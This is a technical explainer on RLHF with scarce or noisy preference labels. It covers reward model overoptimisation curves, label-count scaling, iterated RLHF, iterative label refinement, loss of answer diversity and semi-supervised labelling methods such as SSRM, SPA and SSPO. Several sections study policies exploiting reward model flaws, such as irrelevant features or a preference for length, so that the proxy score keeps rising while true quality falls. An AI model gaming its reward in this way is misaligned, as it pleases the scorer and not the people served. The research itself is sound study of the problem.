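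Ivison and colleagues then changed the prompts but kept the reward models. When a 70-billion-parameter reward model scored answers to GSM8K training questions, test accuracy rose from 46% after SFT to 62%. This reward model was trained on UltraFeedback, a general collection of comparisons, so here unlabelled prompts improved performance on a particular task. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same comparisons, switching away from the UltraFeedback prompts made the results worse. They suggest that this smaller reward model generalised poorly to unfamiliar prompts.

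A broader mixture of prompts, in which unlabelled mathematics and coding prompts replaced some of the UltraFeedback prompts, did less well. The total number of prompts stayed at about 61,000.

| Reward model | Prompts | GSM8K accuracy | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | none | 46.0% | 56.8 |
| 13B | UltraFeedback | 53.0% | 62.2 |
| 13B | mixed | 54.5% | 61.9 |
| 70B | UltraFeedback | 58.0% | 62.8 |
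| 70B | mixed | 56.5% | 62.4 |

Almost all of the average gain over SFT came without the new prompts, and adding them slightly lowered it. Ivison and colleagues think UltraFeedback was already varied enough to cover mathematics and code. A company whose labelled questions are all about deliveries could gain more from new prompts, but its reward model would also score them less accurately.

These experiments used about 61,000 machine-labelled comparisons, so they don't show what would happen with 750. Even with that many labels, new prompts could do serious harm. When the team repeated the recipe on Llama 3 8B with the 70B reward model, the average was 61.3 after SFT and 65.8 after PPO on UltraFeedback prompts. With the mixed prompts it was 58.9, lower than after SFT alone, and the reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6. The paper says only that mixed prompts did not improve performance, and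 one failed run could explain a drop this large.

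## How the reinforcement step does harm when labels are few or unreliable

In the failed run by Ivison and colleagues, reinforcement learning left Llama 3 with a lower average score than SFT alone. A drop like this can have several causes. The reward model may have been trained on too few comparisons to tell good answers from bad ones. It may score the SFT model's answers accurately but not the unfamiliar ones that appear as training goes on. The annotators may have been wrong. Training can also make a model's answers more alike, sometimes while the average answer is getting better. Developers need to know which problem they have, because more comparisons will help a reward model trained on too few, but not one whose annotators all make the same mistake.

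### Noise alone doesn't make answers worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out what happens if a reward model's score is simply the true reward $X$ plus unrelated noise $Z$. If both are normally distributed, answers that score $s$ above average are better than average by

$$s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

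When the noise varies as much as the true reward, half of the apparent improvement is real. Training is then inefficient but not harmful, because higher-scoring answers are still better on average.

Harm begins when training reaches answers for which this relationship breaks down. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. The model writes A and B 49% of the time each and C only 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but an irrelevant feature gives C the highest reward. Suppose the rewards are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. The formula behind DPO, which also describes the ideal result of RLHF, then gives these probabilities:

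| Penalty $\beta$ | A | B | C | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.743 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 25% | 8% | 0.788 |
| 0.1 | 70% | 9% | 21% | 0.767 |
| 0.05 | 31% | 1% | 69% | 0.555 |

This reward model would score well in a test on typical answers, because it ranks A above B and C hardly ever appears. Mild training helps for the same reason, but stronger training makes C the usual answer.

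### The overoptimisation curves

Tracing this rise and fall on a real language model requires measuring the true reward repeatedly, which is too expensive with human judges. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

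They optimised it separately with PPO and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and returns the one that the proxy scores highest, without any training. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of ten answers was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Gold scores for single questions vary erratically like this, and the smooth pattern appears only in averages over many questions.

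The team measured how far the optimised model had moved by $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the square root of its KL divergence from the initial model. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. The average gold score closely followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted numbers that differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty in the RLHF objective. The initial model scores 0. A larger $\alpha$ makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger $\beta$ makes it start falling sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data with up to 1,000 answers per question, then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000, which is a stronger test than fitting existing data well. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at $d=0$,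 so it can't be right very close to that point.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-$n$, the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so the peak lies at

$$d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d^*)=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, so

$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*)=\beta d^*$$

One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the highest best-of-$n$ score, but this is the distance at which that score occurs.

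Suppose $\alpha=0.3$ and $\beta=0.1$ for reinforcement learning. The gold score peaks at 0.74, when $d^*=e^2\approx7.4$, a KL divergence of about 55. Now suppose a project with fewer comparisons has a worse reward model, with $\beta=0.12$.

| KL divergence | Gold score, $\beta=0.10$ | Gold score, $\beta=0.12$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 55 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| 200 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

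The second project does best to stop at a divergence of about 20. If it stops where the first project did, it loses some of its gain, and if it trains much longer, its model ends up worse than it started. This decline doesn't show in the proxy score, which keeps rising.

Later work found similar patterns with other methods and newer models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold score. Leaving out the separate reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimisation. *APLOT* (2025), which proposes a new way to train reward models, tested best-of-$n$ on Qwen2.5 models with 300 unfamiliar prompts. With several existing reward models, the gold score levelled off or fell once the KL divergence passed 2, which corresponds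 to only about 19 answers per prompt. The gold score kept rising over the whole range with the paper's own reward model.

### How many comparisons does a reward model need?

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Above that number, more comparisons improved the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, although $\alpha$ and $\beta$ didn't change as regularly with the number of comparisons as they did with the size of the reward model. Larger reward models needed almost as many comparisons to pass the threshold. The team notes that this last finding contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal results, so it may be specific to this experiment.

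Training the reward model longer on the same comparisons didn't make up for having too few. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686, and four passes lowered it to 0.684 with no change in the gold score. One pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and led to much better answers.

The threshold of 2,000 comes from GPT-3 models and shouldn't be treated as a constant. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) is the most thorough update. The team trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using gold labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For each Qwen3 model, they found the number of drafts, up to 8,192, at which best-of-$n$ reached its highest gold score. That score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is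 the number of comparisons.

That is very slow growth. $\sqrt{\log M}$ is 2.63 for 1,000 comparisons, 3.03 for 10,000 and 3.39 for 100,000, so going from 10,000 to 100,000 improves the answers slightly less than going from 1,000 to 10,000. The exact formula is less certain than the fact that growth is slow, because for the smallest reward model, plain $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy.

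Aouad and colleagues also derive the pattern from a simplified model of the problem, in which every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed reward. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of these rewards, $K$ the permitted KL divergence and $p$ the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, the gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Letting the model move further can help while $K$ is the smaller term. After that, only more comparisons can help. The paper recommends increasing $K$ in proportion to $\log(pM)$. With $p=0.1$, this logarithm is 4.6 for 1,000 comparisons and 9.2 for 100,000. A hundred times as many labels would therefore justify only twice the divergence, and the gain would be about 1.4 times as large. These values can't be used directly as limits for PPO, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far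 more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for a similar effect.

In one respect, the measured curve overstates how well a project with few labels would do, because the experimenters used the gold score to pick the best number of drafts for each reward model, and a company has no gold score. The low end of the curve is also hard to interpret. Each training update used 600 comparisons, so the reward model trained on the fewest comparisons got one update and the one trained on the most got 500. More updates on the same few comparisons might have helped the small runs, though Gao and colleagues' experience with repeated passes suggests they would not have.

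### More comparisons or fresher ones?

A reward model trained on many comparisons can still fail on new kinds of answers, because the comparisons may all involve older kinds. To address this, developers collect comparisons of the trained model's new answers, retrain the reward model and run reinforcement learning again. Meta collected weekly batches of comparisons for Llama 2-Chat for the same purpose.

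Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested overoptimisation in conditions close to partial labelling. In each of four rounds, a gold reward model compared answers to 1,000 AlpacaFarm instructions. They then used PPO to train a Pythia model with 410 million parameters on AlpacaFarm's unlabelled instructions. In the first round, the gold model's score collapsed to below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score no longer collapsed.

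Fresh comparisons help even when their number stays the same. In one version of the experiment, the fourth reward model learnt only from the latest 1,000 comparisons, as many as the first reward model had, and it still prevented the collapse. In another version, it learnt from all four sets, which gave it four times as many comparisons, and the gold scores were higher still. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that more comparisons reduce overoptimisation. The version with only the latest comparisons rests on four training runs instead of the usual eight, and the KL penalty was so weak that the first-round collapse is probably worse than it would be in a careful project.

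Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting every round from the SFT model. When they continued from the last trained model, the model never recovered from overoptimising in the early rounds, even with better reward models. Gains shrank after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained in every version.

### More prompts and larger models

For a company with 9,000 unlabelled questions, a larger pool of prompts may not make up for an imperfect reward model. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, had more than 200,000 prompts for the reinforcement step. They trained GLM4-9B, an open model, with reward models that had learnt from human preferences and, for mathematics and code, from correctness labels. The reward rose throughout training, but scores on mathematics and coding tests rose quickly at first and then hardly at all.

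This plateau shows waste rather than damage. It also doesn't prove that the extra prompts were useless, because the team followed single long runs in which the number of prompts and the amount of training rose together. Repeating a small set of prompts for just as long might have given worse results. Still, the project had far more unlabelled prompts than most companies will ever have, and it got most of its benefit from the early ones.

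Better scoring helped a little more. The table shows averages over five tests of reasoning and knowledge.

| Training | Reward model | Answers per prompt | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | none | none | 50.7 |
| PPO | 9B | 4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 9B | 16 | 53.0 |
| PPO | 32B | 4 | 53.5 |
| PPO | 32B | 16 | 53.6 |

On AlignBench, a test of general chat in Chinese, the smaller reward model did better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one may have fitted the noise in human preferences, in which case a larger model would do little to make up for bad labels. When they varied the reward model's training data in mathematics, adding questions helped more than adding solutions to the same questions.

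They also kept the reward model fixed and made the language model larger. With the 32B reward model, the average gain on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the 9B model to 1.9% for a 200B model (these appear to be percentage points). Gao and colleagues had also found that their 6B model gained less than their 1.2B model. However, the larger model did not overoptimise more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

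RLHF may help larger models less because a stronger model's mistakes are harder for a fixed reward model to detect, or because a stronger model starts with higher scores and has less to gain. The second effect would occur even with a perfect reward model. Hou and colleagues found the smaller gains even with a 200B reward model, so they can't be due only to the reward model being smaller than the language model. In either case, a gain measured on a 7B model is likely to overstate what a much larger model would gain from the same labels.

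### When the demonstrations and comparisons are wrong

So far, the gold reward model has been right by definition. In real projects the labels themselves contain errors, and Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, studied what these errors do to both SFT and DPO. (This Yaowen Ye is not the first author of the paper on steadying preference estimates.)

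The researchers needed tasks with known answers and annotators who made realistic mistakes, so they used small models as annotators. They fine-tuned one small model on correct demonstrations from half of the training set, then had it write demonstrations for the other half. They trained a second copy to compare answers by picking the correct demonstration over a worse answer from a partly trained version of the first. They then trained a larger model on the small models' demonstrations and comparisons.

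| Task | Small annotator | Model in training | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 2B | 7B | correct final answer |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 7B | 70B | correct final answer |
| Database queries (BIRD) | 2B | 70B | correct result when run |
| Safe instruction following (SaferPaca) | 2B | 7B | win rate judged by GPT-4o |

SFT worked fairly well. The larger models outperformed the small models whose demonstrations they were trained on, but did far worse than the same models trained on correct demonstrations. That left plenty of room for comparisons to help. However, several rounds of DPO, each on fresh pairs of the model's own answers, brought little or no improvement over SFT and in some cases made the model worse.

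To find out why DPO had not improved the model in the mathematics task, the researchers replaced the annotator with one that checked answers against the key. DPO then improved the model, even though it started from the same flawed demonstrations. They also varied the penalty for moving away from the SFT model. With perfect comparisons, a weak penalty worked best, because the model had to change a lot to unlearn its many errors. With unreliable comparisons, a weak penalty caused overoptimisation, and only a narrow range of strong penalties brought any gain. But a strong penalty also limited how far the model could correct the mistakes that the SFT model had learnt from the annotator. No setting of the penalty both protected the model from bad comparisons and let it unlearn those mistakes.

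Iterative label refinement (ILR) is an alternative that uses the comparisons to repair the demonstrations. It first splits the demonstrations in half and fine-tunes one model on each half. Each model then answers the prompts in the other half, since on its own half it would tend to repeat the errors it had memorised. The annotator compares each new answer with the existing demonstration. New answers that the annotator prefers replace the old ones, up to 15% of the demonstrations per round, starting with the most confident choices. Finally, the original pretrained model goes through SFT again on the repaired set, so nothing carries over from the previous round's parameters.

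Suppose 600 of 1,000 demonstrations are correct, new answers to the same prompts are correct in 650 cases, and the errors in the two sets are independent. Both answers are then correct for 390 prompts, only the old one for 210, and only the new one for 260. An annotator who picks the correct answer 70% of the time gets 329 of the 470 disputed prompts right. If there is no limit per round, this raises the number of correct demonstrations from 600 to 719, or about 72% of the set.

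Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt write that the set of demonstrations improves as long as the annotator picks the better answer more than half the time. That depends on the new answers being at least as good as the old ones. If only 500 of the new answers were correct, an annotator who was right 55% of the time would reduce the number of correct demonstrations from 600 to 575. In their experiments, the new answers were usually better. Even so, replacing demonstrations at random, without any comparisons, made the models worse on every task.

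ILR did better than DPO in all four settings. In mathematics, its gains were larger for the 70B model than for the 7B one. These are the accuracies for the 7B model, including two variants of DPO:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO adjusted for noisy labels (cDPO) | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| DPO on comparisons of new answers with old demonstrations | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
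| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

The third row is a control in which DPO gets the kind of comparisons that ILR uses. These help only slightly, so ILR's benefit must come mostly from repairing the demonstrations and restarting training.

The team repeated the test with people. Online workers spent one to two minutes writing each of 1,000 demonstrations for general instructions, and up to a minute on each comparison. One worker explained "random forest" as an unmapped forest in nature, and in the comparison step another worker replaced this with the model's description of the machine learning method. After two rounds with Llama 3 70B, ILR again beat DPO, but DPO improved on SFT this time. The results looked most like the simulations with bad demonstrations and reliable comparisons. People seem to be fairly good at choosing between two answers to an everyday instruction, even in a hurry.

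### How much of the failure is RLHF's fault?

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt acknowledge that their experiment never trained a reward model or ran PPO. This somewhat weakens it as evidence against RLHF, but switching to PPO would probably not remove the problem. Their DPO already used fresh answers in every round, so it wasn't training on outdated pairs. Gao and colleagues found that PPO overoptimises too, and in tests by Ivison and colleagues, PPO beat DPO by only 0.7 points on average.

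Much of the outright damage depends on how strong the KL penalty is and how long training runs. In the mathematics runs, accuracy fell with every further round of DPO, so stopping after the first would have avoided most of the loss. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on the settings. A project that holds back a few hundred carefully checked questions can test the model as it trains and keep the best version, or go back to the SFT model. This prevents RLHF from making the model much worse on the questions tested, but it can't produce an improvement that the comparisons don't support.

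A better reward model would solve part of the problem. In the database task, a 2B annotator judged a 70B model, and few developers would choose such a weak annotator. Gao and colleagues found that overoptimisation decreased steadily as reward models grew, and Wolf and colleagues got higher gold scores from a reward model with 160 million parameters than from one with 70 million. In both studies, though, the gold labels were correct by definition, so the reward models had no label errors to learn, whereas a larger reward model trained on faulty labels can also learn the errors more exactly.

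The result then depends heavily on what kind of errors the labels contain. When Aouad and colleagues added random errors that reversed about a third of the 300,000 labels, the gold score still rose with the number of comparisons in much the same way. Random errors partly cancel out because they point in different directions, but errors that labellers share do not. If all the company's staff mistake a confident tone for accuracy, 10,000 comparisons will teach the reward model to prefer a confident tone even more reliably than 1,000 would. The small models' mistakes were systematic in this way, which may be why versions of DPO designed for random noise helped so little.

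This last problem would remain with PPO, a well-chosen penalty and a large reward model. ILR doesn't solve it either, since it relies on the same annotators. It limits the damage because a wrong comparison can only put one bad answer into the training set, whereas RLHF training can keep pushing the model toward answers that exploit the same mistake. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt suggest reinforcement learning after ILR as the next step, but nobody tried it in this experiment. ILR also needs a demonstration, even a poor one, for every prompt, so the company could use it on its 1,000 answered questions but not directly on the other 9,000.

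### Loss of variety

Even with good labels, reinforcement learning can narrow the range of a model's answers. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared SFT, RLHF and best-of-$n$ sampling in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. RLHF generalised better than SFT to inputs unlike those in training, but its outputs were less varied. They call this a trade-off and conclude that which method to use should depend on the application.

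Newer studies only partly agree that reinforcement learning generalises better than SFT. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), models learnt one task about their own behaviour and were then tested on a range of others. Every recipe that included SFT lowered the model's scores on those other tests compared with before training, even when reinforcement learning followed, while every recipe with reinforcement learning alone raised them. The paper attributes the drop to SFT locking the model into one answer format. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), however, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks once the demonstrations included varied instructions and worked reasoning. Much of SFT's apparent weakness came from training on prompts that always had the same wording. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) supports this with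 a theoretical result that SFT generalises well to problems whose solution methods appear often enough in the demonstrations. A company whose 1,000 demonstrations all concern deliveries may therefore see an advantage for RLHF that more varied demonstrations would remove.

The loss of variety has a simple mathematical cause, which *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) sets out for a population with conflicting preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model writes each half the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward is $\log(0.6/0.4)$. The ideal model after RLHF or DPO then writes A with probability

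$$\frac{0.6^{1/\beta}}{0.6^{1/\beta}+0.4^{1/\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is again the penalty. At $\beta=1$ this is 60%, matching the population. At $\beta=0.1$ it is 98%, so the answer that 40% of people prefer almost disappears.

Having few labels makes this worse. Suppose people are evenly divided and ten of them compare the two answers. They will split 6–4 or more unevenly about three times in four, and with a reward model that fits a 6–4 split, this chance majority will become a near-certain choice. Real reward models share information between prompts, which softens the effect, but the same thing can happen with a style that appears in only a handful of comparisons.

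Someone who asks a customer-service model one question may never notice the narrowing, but it matters when a developer draws several answers to find a good one. It can also stall training. If the model had written four identical drafts to the kettle question, all would have had the same score, and the update would have been zero. Wolf and colleagues saw something similar when they continued training from the previous round's model. Its answers had become so uniform that later rounds could barely improve them.

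SFT can cause the same problem, especially if a developer repeats a small set of demonstrations many times. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compared three amounts of SFT on mathematics. In the table, entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and the last column gives the chance of at least one correct solution in several attempts.

| Amount of SFT | Entropy | Correct on one attempt | Correct on at least one of several |
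|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 0.281 | 9.7% | 23.4% |
| Moderate | 0.184 | 15.2% | 30.5% |
| Too much | 0.024 | 15.8% | 27.0% |

The model with the most SFT scores best when each question gets one attempt. But over several attempts, it finds a correct solution less often than the moderately trained model does, so a reinforcement step has fewer correct solutions to reinforce. A developer who picks the SFT model by its single-attempt score could choose the wrong starting point.

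Some of the variety lost in the reinforcement step can be recovered. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a reward for novelty to the reward model's score. On MT-Bench, a set of general questions outside the training data, the resulting models gave more varied answers than ordinary RLHF models, and GPT-4 rated those answers higher.

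## Filling in the missing comparisons and choosing what people label

Suppose the company's staff have compared two draft answers to each of 1,000 questions, and another 9,000 pairs are still unlabelled. The company could have a model judge those pairs and train on its judgments as pseudo-labels. Or it could pay for more human comparisons and try to choose the pairs that would teach the model most.

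### Training on confident predictions

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, had a reward model label most of its own training data. Their method, SSRM, uses a model that reads a prompt with two answers, A and B, and predicts the letter of the better one. It works as follows:

1. Train the model on the human comparisons.
2. Have it predict the better answer in every unjudged pair.
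3. Keep the pairs where it gives its prediction a probability of at least 0.8.
4. Train it further on the human comparisons and these pairs together, then return to step 2.

Each round re-evaluates all the unlabelled pairs, so a pair accepted in one round can be rejected or have its preferred response switched in the next.

If the model gives A a 60% chance of being better and the pseudo-label records that 60%, the model already matches the label and learns nothing. SSRM instead records A as the winner. Training then pushes the probability above 60% whether or not A is better, so the threshold is used to keep only pairs the model has probably judged correctly. The model can still learn from these pairs. For example, if it recognises good answers about delivery by their dates, and these answers also tend to include a tracking link, it may come to value the link in answers without a date.

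The team used about 700,000 comparisons from eight public collections and hid most of the preference labels. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs where random guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Human comparisons | Accuracy after these alone | After three rounds of SSRM | With every pair labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 175,000 | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43,750 | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |

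SSRM closed 76% of the gap to full labelling for Gemma and 88% for Llama 3. But SSRM also retrained on the human comparisons in every round, so some of the gain may come from the extra training on them. Gemma scored 52.4% after training on 175,000 comparisons, hardly better than guessing, which suggests it still had a lot to learn from them. The main results don't include a model that kept training on the human comparisons alone.

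The size of the gain also depends on how many labels the experimenters hid. For Llama 3, He and colleagues kept only a sixteenth of the labels, because with a quarter the unlabelled pairs would have added little. Even that sixteenth is 44 times as many comparisons as the company has.

The better reward model also led to a better language model. The team used Gemma's reward model to label pairs for DPO, once before the three rounds and once after them. The language model scored 1.41 out of 10 on MT-Bench with no preference training, 1.76 with the earlier labels and 2.29 with the later ones. All three scores are very low, so they are weak evidence about how a capable assistant would respond to the same training.

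### How confident mistakes reinforce themselves

Training on pseudo-labels can strengthen a model's existing mistakes, a problem known as confirmation bias. Suppose the staff preferred the longer answer in 700 of their 1,000 pairs, usually because it contained a step that the shorter one left out. The reward model learns to use length as a clue, and it is most confident when one answer is much longer than the other. If 4,000 such pairs pass the threshold and the model prefers the longer answer in 3,900 of them, the longer answer wins 4,600 of the 5,000 training pairs, or 92%, compared with 70% in the staff's verdicts.

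The next model relies on length even more, so more pairs pass the threshold. If the staff would have chosen the longer answer in only 2,800 of those 4,000 pairs, at least 1,100 pseudo-labels are wrong. The threshold can't filter out these errors, because it removes only low-confidence labels.

One of the SSRM results fits this pattern. PairRM, a small ready-made reward model, was trained for three rounds with no new human labels. Its average accuracy rose from 58.0% to 70.1%, but on a category called Chat Hard it fell from 53.3% to 43.0%, worse than guessing. He and colleagues explain that this category favours simpler answers, while the ordinary Chat category favours longer ones. Training on its own labels may have led PairRM to score long answers higher. But Gemma reached only 37.5% on Chat Hard with every pair labelled by the datasets' own annotators, so a small model can also learn this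 preference from human labels. Llama 3 improved on Chat Hard, from 40.8% to 59.2%.

A confidence threshold is only as reliable as the model's calibration, meaning how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Gemma was somewhat underconfident at first and better calibrated after SSRM. The team could check this because it had the hidden verdicts, but the company would have to hold back some of its own comparisons. If it held back 200 and only 50 passed the threshold, an accuracy of 80% on those 50 would have a standard error of nearly six points, so the company could detect a very inaccurate judge but not much more.

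### When the model also writes the answers

The company may have 9,000 questions with no answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, first train a model with DPO on a small set of human comparisons. The model then writes two answers to each new question and labels the better one using the implicit reward that DPO gives it. Another round of DPO trains the model on these labels, and the process repeats with new questions. SSRM discards uncertain pairs, but this method, SPA, keeps them and softens their labels, so that the loss treats those labels as possibly wrong.

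Starting from 2,000 comparisons, SPA raised a fine-tuned Mistral 7B model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 7.6% to 15.4%. GPT-4 Turbo judges this test by comparing a model's answers with fixed reference answers, and these win rates are corrected for its preference for long answers. The model's own verdicts also worked better than PairRM's. But the same model writes and judges the answers, so a false belief about the refund rules is likely to affect both. Softening doesn't help if the model is sure of the false belief. SPA also relies on exact wording, as Razin and colleagues found DPO-style judges do.

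### Sorting single answers with a cut-off score

Many companies have single answers that nobody has compared with others, such as old replies to customers. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of comparisons to sort such answers into good and bad. Its method, SSPO, then makes the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely.

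The language model supplies the score:

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, so the score is the average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant $\beta$. An answer scores highly if the model assigns high probability to its wording. The loss on human comparisons pushes the preferred answer's score above the rejected one's by a set margin.

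To place the cut-off $\delta$, SSPO looks at how the scores of preferred and rejected answers are distributed. If these distributions are $p_w$ and $p_l$, and a fraction $q$ of the single answers is good, the share of sorting errors is

$$R(\delta)=q\int_{-\infty}^{\delta}p_w(r)\,dr+(1-q)\int_{\delta}^{\infty}p_l(r)\,dr$$

The first integral covers the good answers that fall below the cut-off, and the second covers the bad answers above it. SSPO chooses the $\delta$ that makes $R$ smallest. Suppose both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and $q$ is one half. If their means are 1 and −1, the best cut-off is 0 and 16% of the answers are on the wrong side. If the means are 0.5 and −0.5, the best cut-off is still 0, but 31% of the answers are on the wrong side.

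The true distributions are unknown, so SSPO estimates them from the labelled pairs. It places a small bell curve on each observed score and averages the curves, a technique called kernel density estimation. It repeats this for every batch and moves the cut-off only 5% of the way towards the new estimate, so one odd batch can't shift it far. $q$ is also unknown, so SSPO sets it to one half, which worked best of the five values tested.

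The loss for a single answer is $-\log\sigma(r_\theta-\delta)$ if it lies above the cut-off and $-\log\sigma(\delta-r_\theta)$ if it lies below. The total loss combines the labelled pairs with the single answers:

$$\mathcal{L}=\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}}+(1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{single}},\qquad \gamma=\max\Big\{\frac{n_L}{n_L+n_U},\;e^{-\lambda\tau}\Big\}$$

where $n_L$ is the number of labelled pairs, $n_U$ the number of single answers, $\tau$ the training step and $\lambda$ the rate of decay. At the start, $\gamma$ is 1 and only the human comparisons count. With $\lambda=0.001$, it falls to 0.37 after 1,000 steps. With 611 pairs and 20,786 single answers, it stops falling at 0.029, after about 3,600 steps. The schedule gives the model time to learn from people before its own pseudo-labels take over.

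In SSPO's formula, the push on an answer above the cut-off is proportional to $\sigma(\delta-r_\theta)$, which is 0.5 right at the cut-off but only about 0.05 three units above it. Answers far above the cut-off therefore get a weak push, although Lee, Lim and colleagues describe it as strong. SSPO gives the most weight to answers near the cut-off, where the sorting is least certain, whereas SSRM leaves such uncertain cases out.

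### How much does the sorting add?

The team trained on 1% or 10% of the comparisons in UltraFeedback (611 or 6,113 pairs). SSPO also used the 20,786 single answers, which came from UltraChat, a collection of assistant conversations. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. The team ran the control in the last row only with Mistral.

| Method | Mistral 7B, 1% | Mistral 7B, 10% | Llama 3 8B, 1% | Llama 3 8B, 10% |
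|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.0% | 18.0% | 12.1% | 13.0% |
| SSRM | 14.9% | 16.2% | 14.9% | 15.1% |
| SPA | 18.2% | 19.1% | 13.4% | 14.5% |
| SSPO | 26.7% | 30.0% | 14.8% | 20.7% |
| DPO plus SFT on the extra answers | 26.5% | 29.5% | – | – |

With Mistral, SSPO scored 26.7% using 1% of the comparisons, while SPA scored 18.2% with the same number and 19.1% with ten times as many. SSPO also trains on UltraChat answers, which plain DPO doesn't use, while SPA generates its own. Plain DPO scored 17.0%, and adding ordinary SFT on the UltraChat answers, treating them all as good, raised that to 26.5%. Imitating the extra answers therefore accounts for 9.5 of the 9.7 points that SSPO gained over DPO, and sorting them into good and bad adds the other 0.2.

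SimPO, a variant of DPO, is a closer match because SSPO takes its score from SimPO. SimPO plus SFT scored 25.1% with 1% of the comparisons and 27.3% with 10%, which is 1.6 and 2.7 points below SSPO. The comparison with DPO plus SFT suggests that most of SSPO's gain comes from having more data, although Lee, Lim and colleagues conclude that its advantage comes from sorting the answers and not just from the additional data.

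The DPO baseline also had little chance to learn. It made a single pass over 611 pairs in batches of 64, or about ten updates, at a twentieth of SSPO's learning rate. The team tried a range of learning rates for each method, but ten small updates may hardly have changed the starting model.

SSPO's lead was much less consistent outside this setting. On Llama 3 with 1% of the comparisons, SSRM matched it. On a set of medical comparisons, plain DPO had the best length-controlled win rate for a Mistral-based model trained on 1% of the data. Even in the main experiment, SPA with 10% of the comparisons had a slightly higher win rate without length control than SSPO with 1% (18.7% vs. 18.1%).

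The schedule makes a small difference. With Mistral and 1% of the comparisons, keeping $\gamma$ at 0.5 throughout gave 26.0%, which is 0.7 points below the full method.

The cheaper option for the company is to try fine-tuning on its old replies first, if they are good enough. Sorting good replies from bad could matter more for a mixed archive, where half the replies are curt or wrong, than for a public collection that developers already use for SFT.

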